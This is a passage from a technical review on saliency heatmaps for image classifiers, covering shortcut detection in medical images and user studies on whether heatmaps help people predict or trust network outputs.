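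The X-ray case fits these results better than it first seems to, because the letter was visible, it appeared in ordinary images from the collection, and the maps were for the class it triggered. According to Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps can confirm a shortcut only if the image contains the shortcut and the map is for the class associated with it. Khorram and colleagues met these conditions without knowing what to look for, because the shortcut was already in their data.

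### Auditing many images at once

Looking at heatmaps one by one also makes it easy to miss a pattern. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments and averages the heatmap over each one. The resulting tables revealed shortcuts that barely affected accuracy, so an accuracy test could have missed them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups heatmaps by where they locate the evidence, to separate several shortcuts in one network.

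People can't recognize some shortcuts even when a heatmap marks the right place. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. If one sex is more common among the patients with a disease in the training data, a network may use those features for its diagnosis. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for such shortcuts in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* by comparing three networks: the one under audit, one trained on the same task with data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. For each network, they rank the regions of every image by average heatmap value and take each region's median rank over the test set.

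Suppose the sex-predicting network ranks four regions 1, 2, 3, 4. If the audited network ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, its rank correlation with the sex-predicting network is 0.8. If the balanced network ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1, its correlation is −1. The audited network then seems to use the same regions as the sex-predicting network, which suggests a shortcut. In tests on celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations varied with how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data. Weakening the suspect regions also reduced the gaps in accuracy between groups, which is better evidence of a shortcut than the correlation alone. The method doesn't require anyone to see the shortcut, but the auditor must suspect sex, or some other attribute, before starting.

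Planted shortcuts remain a standard test in 2026. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that receive both an image and a text, and estimates how much each contributes to a prediction. When the researchers planted a marker in images of handwritten digits, the image's average share rose from 39.6% to 74.9%. Their method flagged every prediction that relied on an image shortcut and 73.8% of those that relied on a text shortcut, with no false alarms. It also located the planted image markers with an IoU of 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on a medical collection, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best competing method. However, the test sets had only 10 to 15 inputs per group before filtering, and the method needs a reference set to show what normal predictions look like.

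### Why the I-GOS team gave up Excitation Backprop

The Oregon State University team behind I-GOS and the X-ray case had used Excitation Backprop in an earlier project, XNN, which trained a small extra network to condense a classifier's internal activations into a few features and displayed them as heatmaps. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the team found Excitation Backprop was not always reliable, despite its high pointing-game scores. Objects usually stand out from their surroundings, so a map that only marks strong edges can score well even if it has nothing to do with the classification. The team wanted heatmaps with a causal link to the network's output, so it adopted the deletion and insertion scores as its standard and developed methods that optimise similar quantities.

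This account explains the decision, but it is weak evidence against Excitation Backprop because it includes no measurements of the unreliable maps. *iGOS++* supports the same criticism by citing the 2018 scrambling tests, which did not include Excitation Backprop. The later findings of Sixt and colleagues on the $z^+$ rule support it better, though they apply mainly to plain maps computed all the way back to the pixels.

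The project also made the team wary of asking people whether they trust an explanation. In many of its user studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in the network but did not improve their predictions of its output, and sometimes made them worse. The team also warns against judging explanations by how well people do the network's own task. People without specialist training quickly learned to sort breast cancer cells almost as well as the network, so explanations did not help them. XNN's explanations did help people tell similar gulls apart, raising their accuracy from 56% to 72%, but learning to recognise gulls is different from learning how the network recognises them.

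### Heatmaps that make wrong answers convincing

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a larger project of 19 studies with 50 participants each, found a similar problem with trust. In one type of study, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for a classifier of bird species, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For everyday ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

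Another task tested whether heatmaps for different classes help people choose between the classes. Participants saw four Grad-CAM maps for the same image, each for a different class, and had to pick the one for the correct class. The class names were hidden so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Images | Network's top prediction correct | Network's top prediction wrong |
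|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

The maps therefore contained useful information when the network was right, but hardly any when it was wrong, which is when users most need help. The pointing game and two other localisation measures did not predict people's answers. Participants still liked having explanations. For low-risk uses, they would on average prefer a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate. For high-risk uses, the average was 10.9 points.

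Some researchers still rely on ratings. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps on whether the maps gave enough information and made the classification seem trustworthy. These ratings can't measure whether the students understood the network any better.

### Predicting what the network will do

Shitole and colleagues at Oregon State tested people's understanding of a network by asking them to predict its behaviour. They divided 60 engineering students into three groups. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another saw I-GOS maps, and the third saw the team's structured attention graphs, which show several sufficient regions at once. For each of ten photographs, participants saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the network would more confidently assign to the original class.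 They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

Participants got an average of 8.6 out of 10 questions right with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, when guessing would give 5. Without an explanation, the average was 57%, according to the team's retrospective. Both kinds of heatmap lowered accuracy slightly, though not significantly, perhaps because they drew attention to one region when others were also sufficient. People who saw heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, whereas those who saw graphs were more confident when they were right.

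People took about 70% longer with the graphs than with the heatmaps. The graphs also needed a good interface, which highlighted the related parts of the graph when someone clicked on an answer. The team tested two reduced versions with another 40 students, and both did significantly worse than the full version. Without the highlighting, accuracy was 66%, still significantly better than with either heatmap.

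The task suited the graphs very well because they show the network's confidence for partly hidden versions of the photograph, and the questions were about other partly hidden versions of the same photograph. So the study provides good evidence that a single heatmap is not enough to predict what happens when parts of an image are hidden. It doesn't test whether heatmaps help people learn a general rule that the network follows.

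In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict a network's output. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. Participants studied 15 images in three sessions, with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. After each session they predicted the network's output for seven new images without heatmaps. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. One control group saw maps, made without the classifier, of whatever stands out in the image.

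In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted its output correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps. People who had seen control maps scored 61.4%, so seeing a picture alone did not help. In the second task, on two plant families with similar leaves, people's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 86.3% with SmoothGrad. Plain gradients and integrated gradients also helped significantly, but Grad-CAM did not. In the third task, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped.

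Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. If people learn that the network relies on the snow, they can apply that rule to new images, but learning that it relies on the ears helps little when both species have ears that differ only in shape. In support of this, they found that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A printed letter on an X-ray is more like the snow than the ears, because highlighting its location is enough to show that something is wrong.

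Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help people, and some of the least helpful methods had the best scores. But the methods also differed in how detailed and readable their maps were, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated the effect of explanation correctness by simulating both the classifier and its explanations. They used line graphs instead of photographs so that the 200 participants could not rely on what they knew about the objects. The highlighted stretch overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's decision in 20 more rounds. They did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.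 Small differences in faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users, at least in this task. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.
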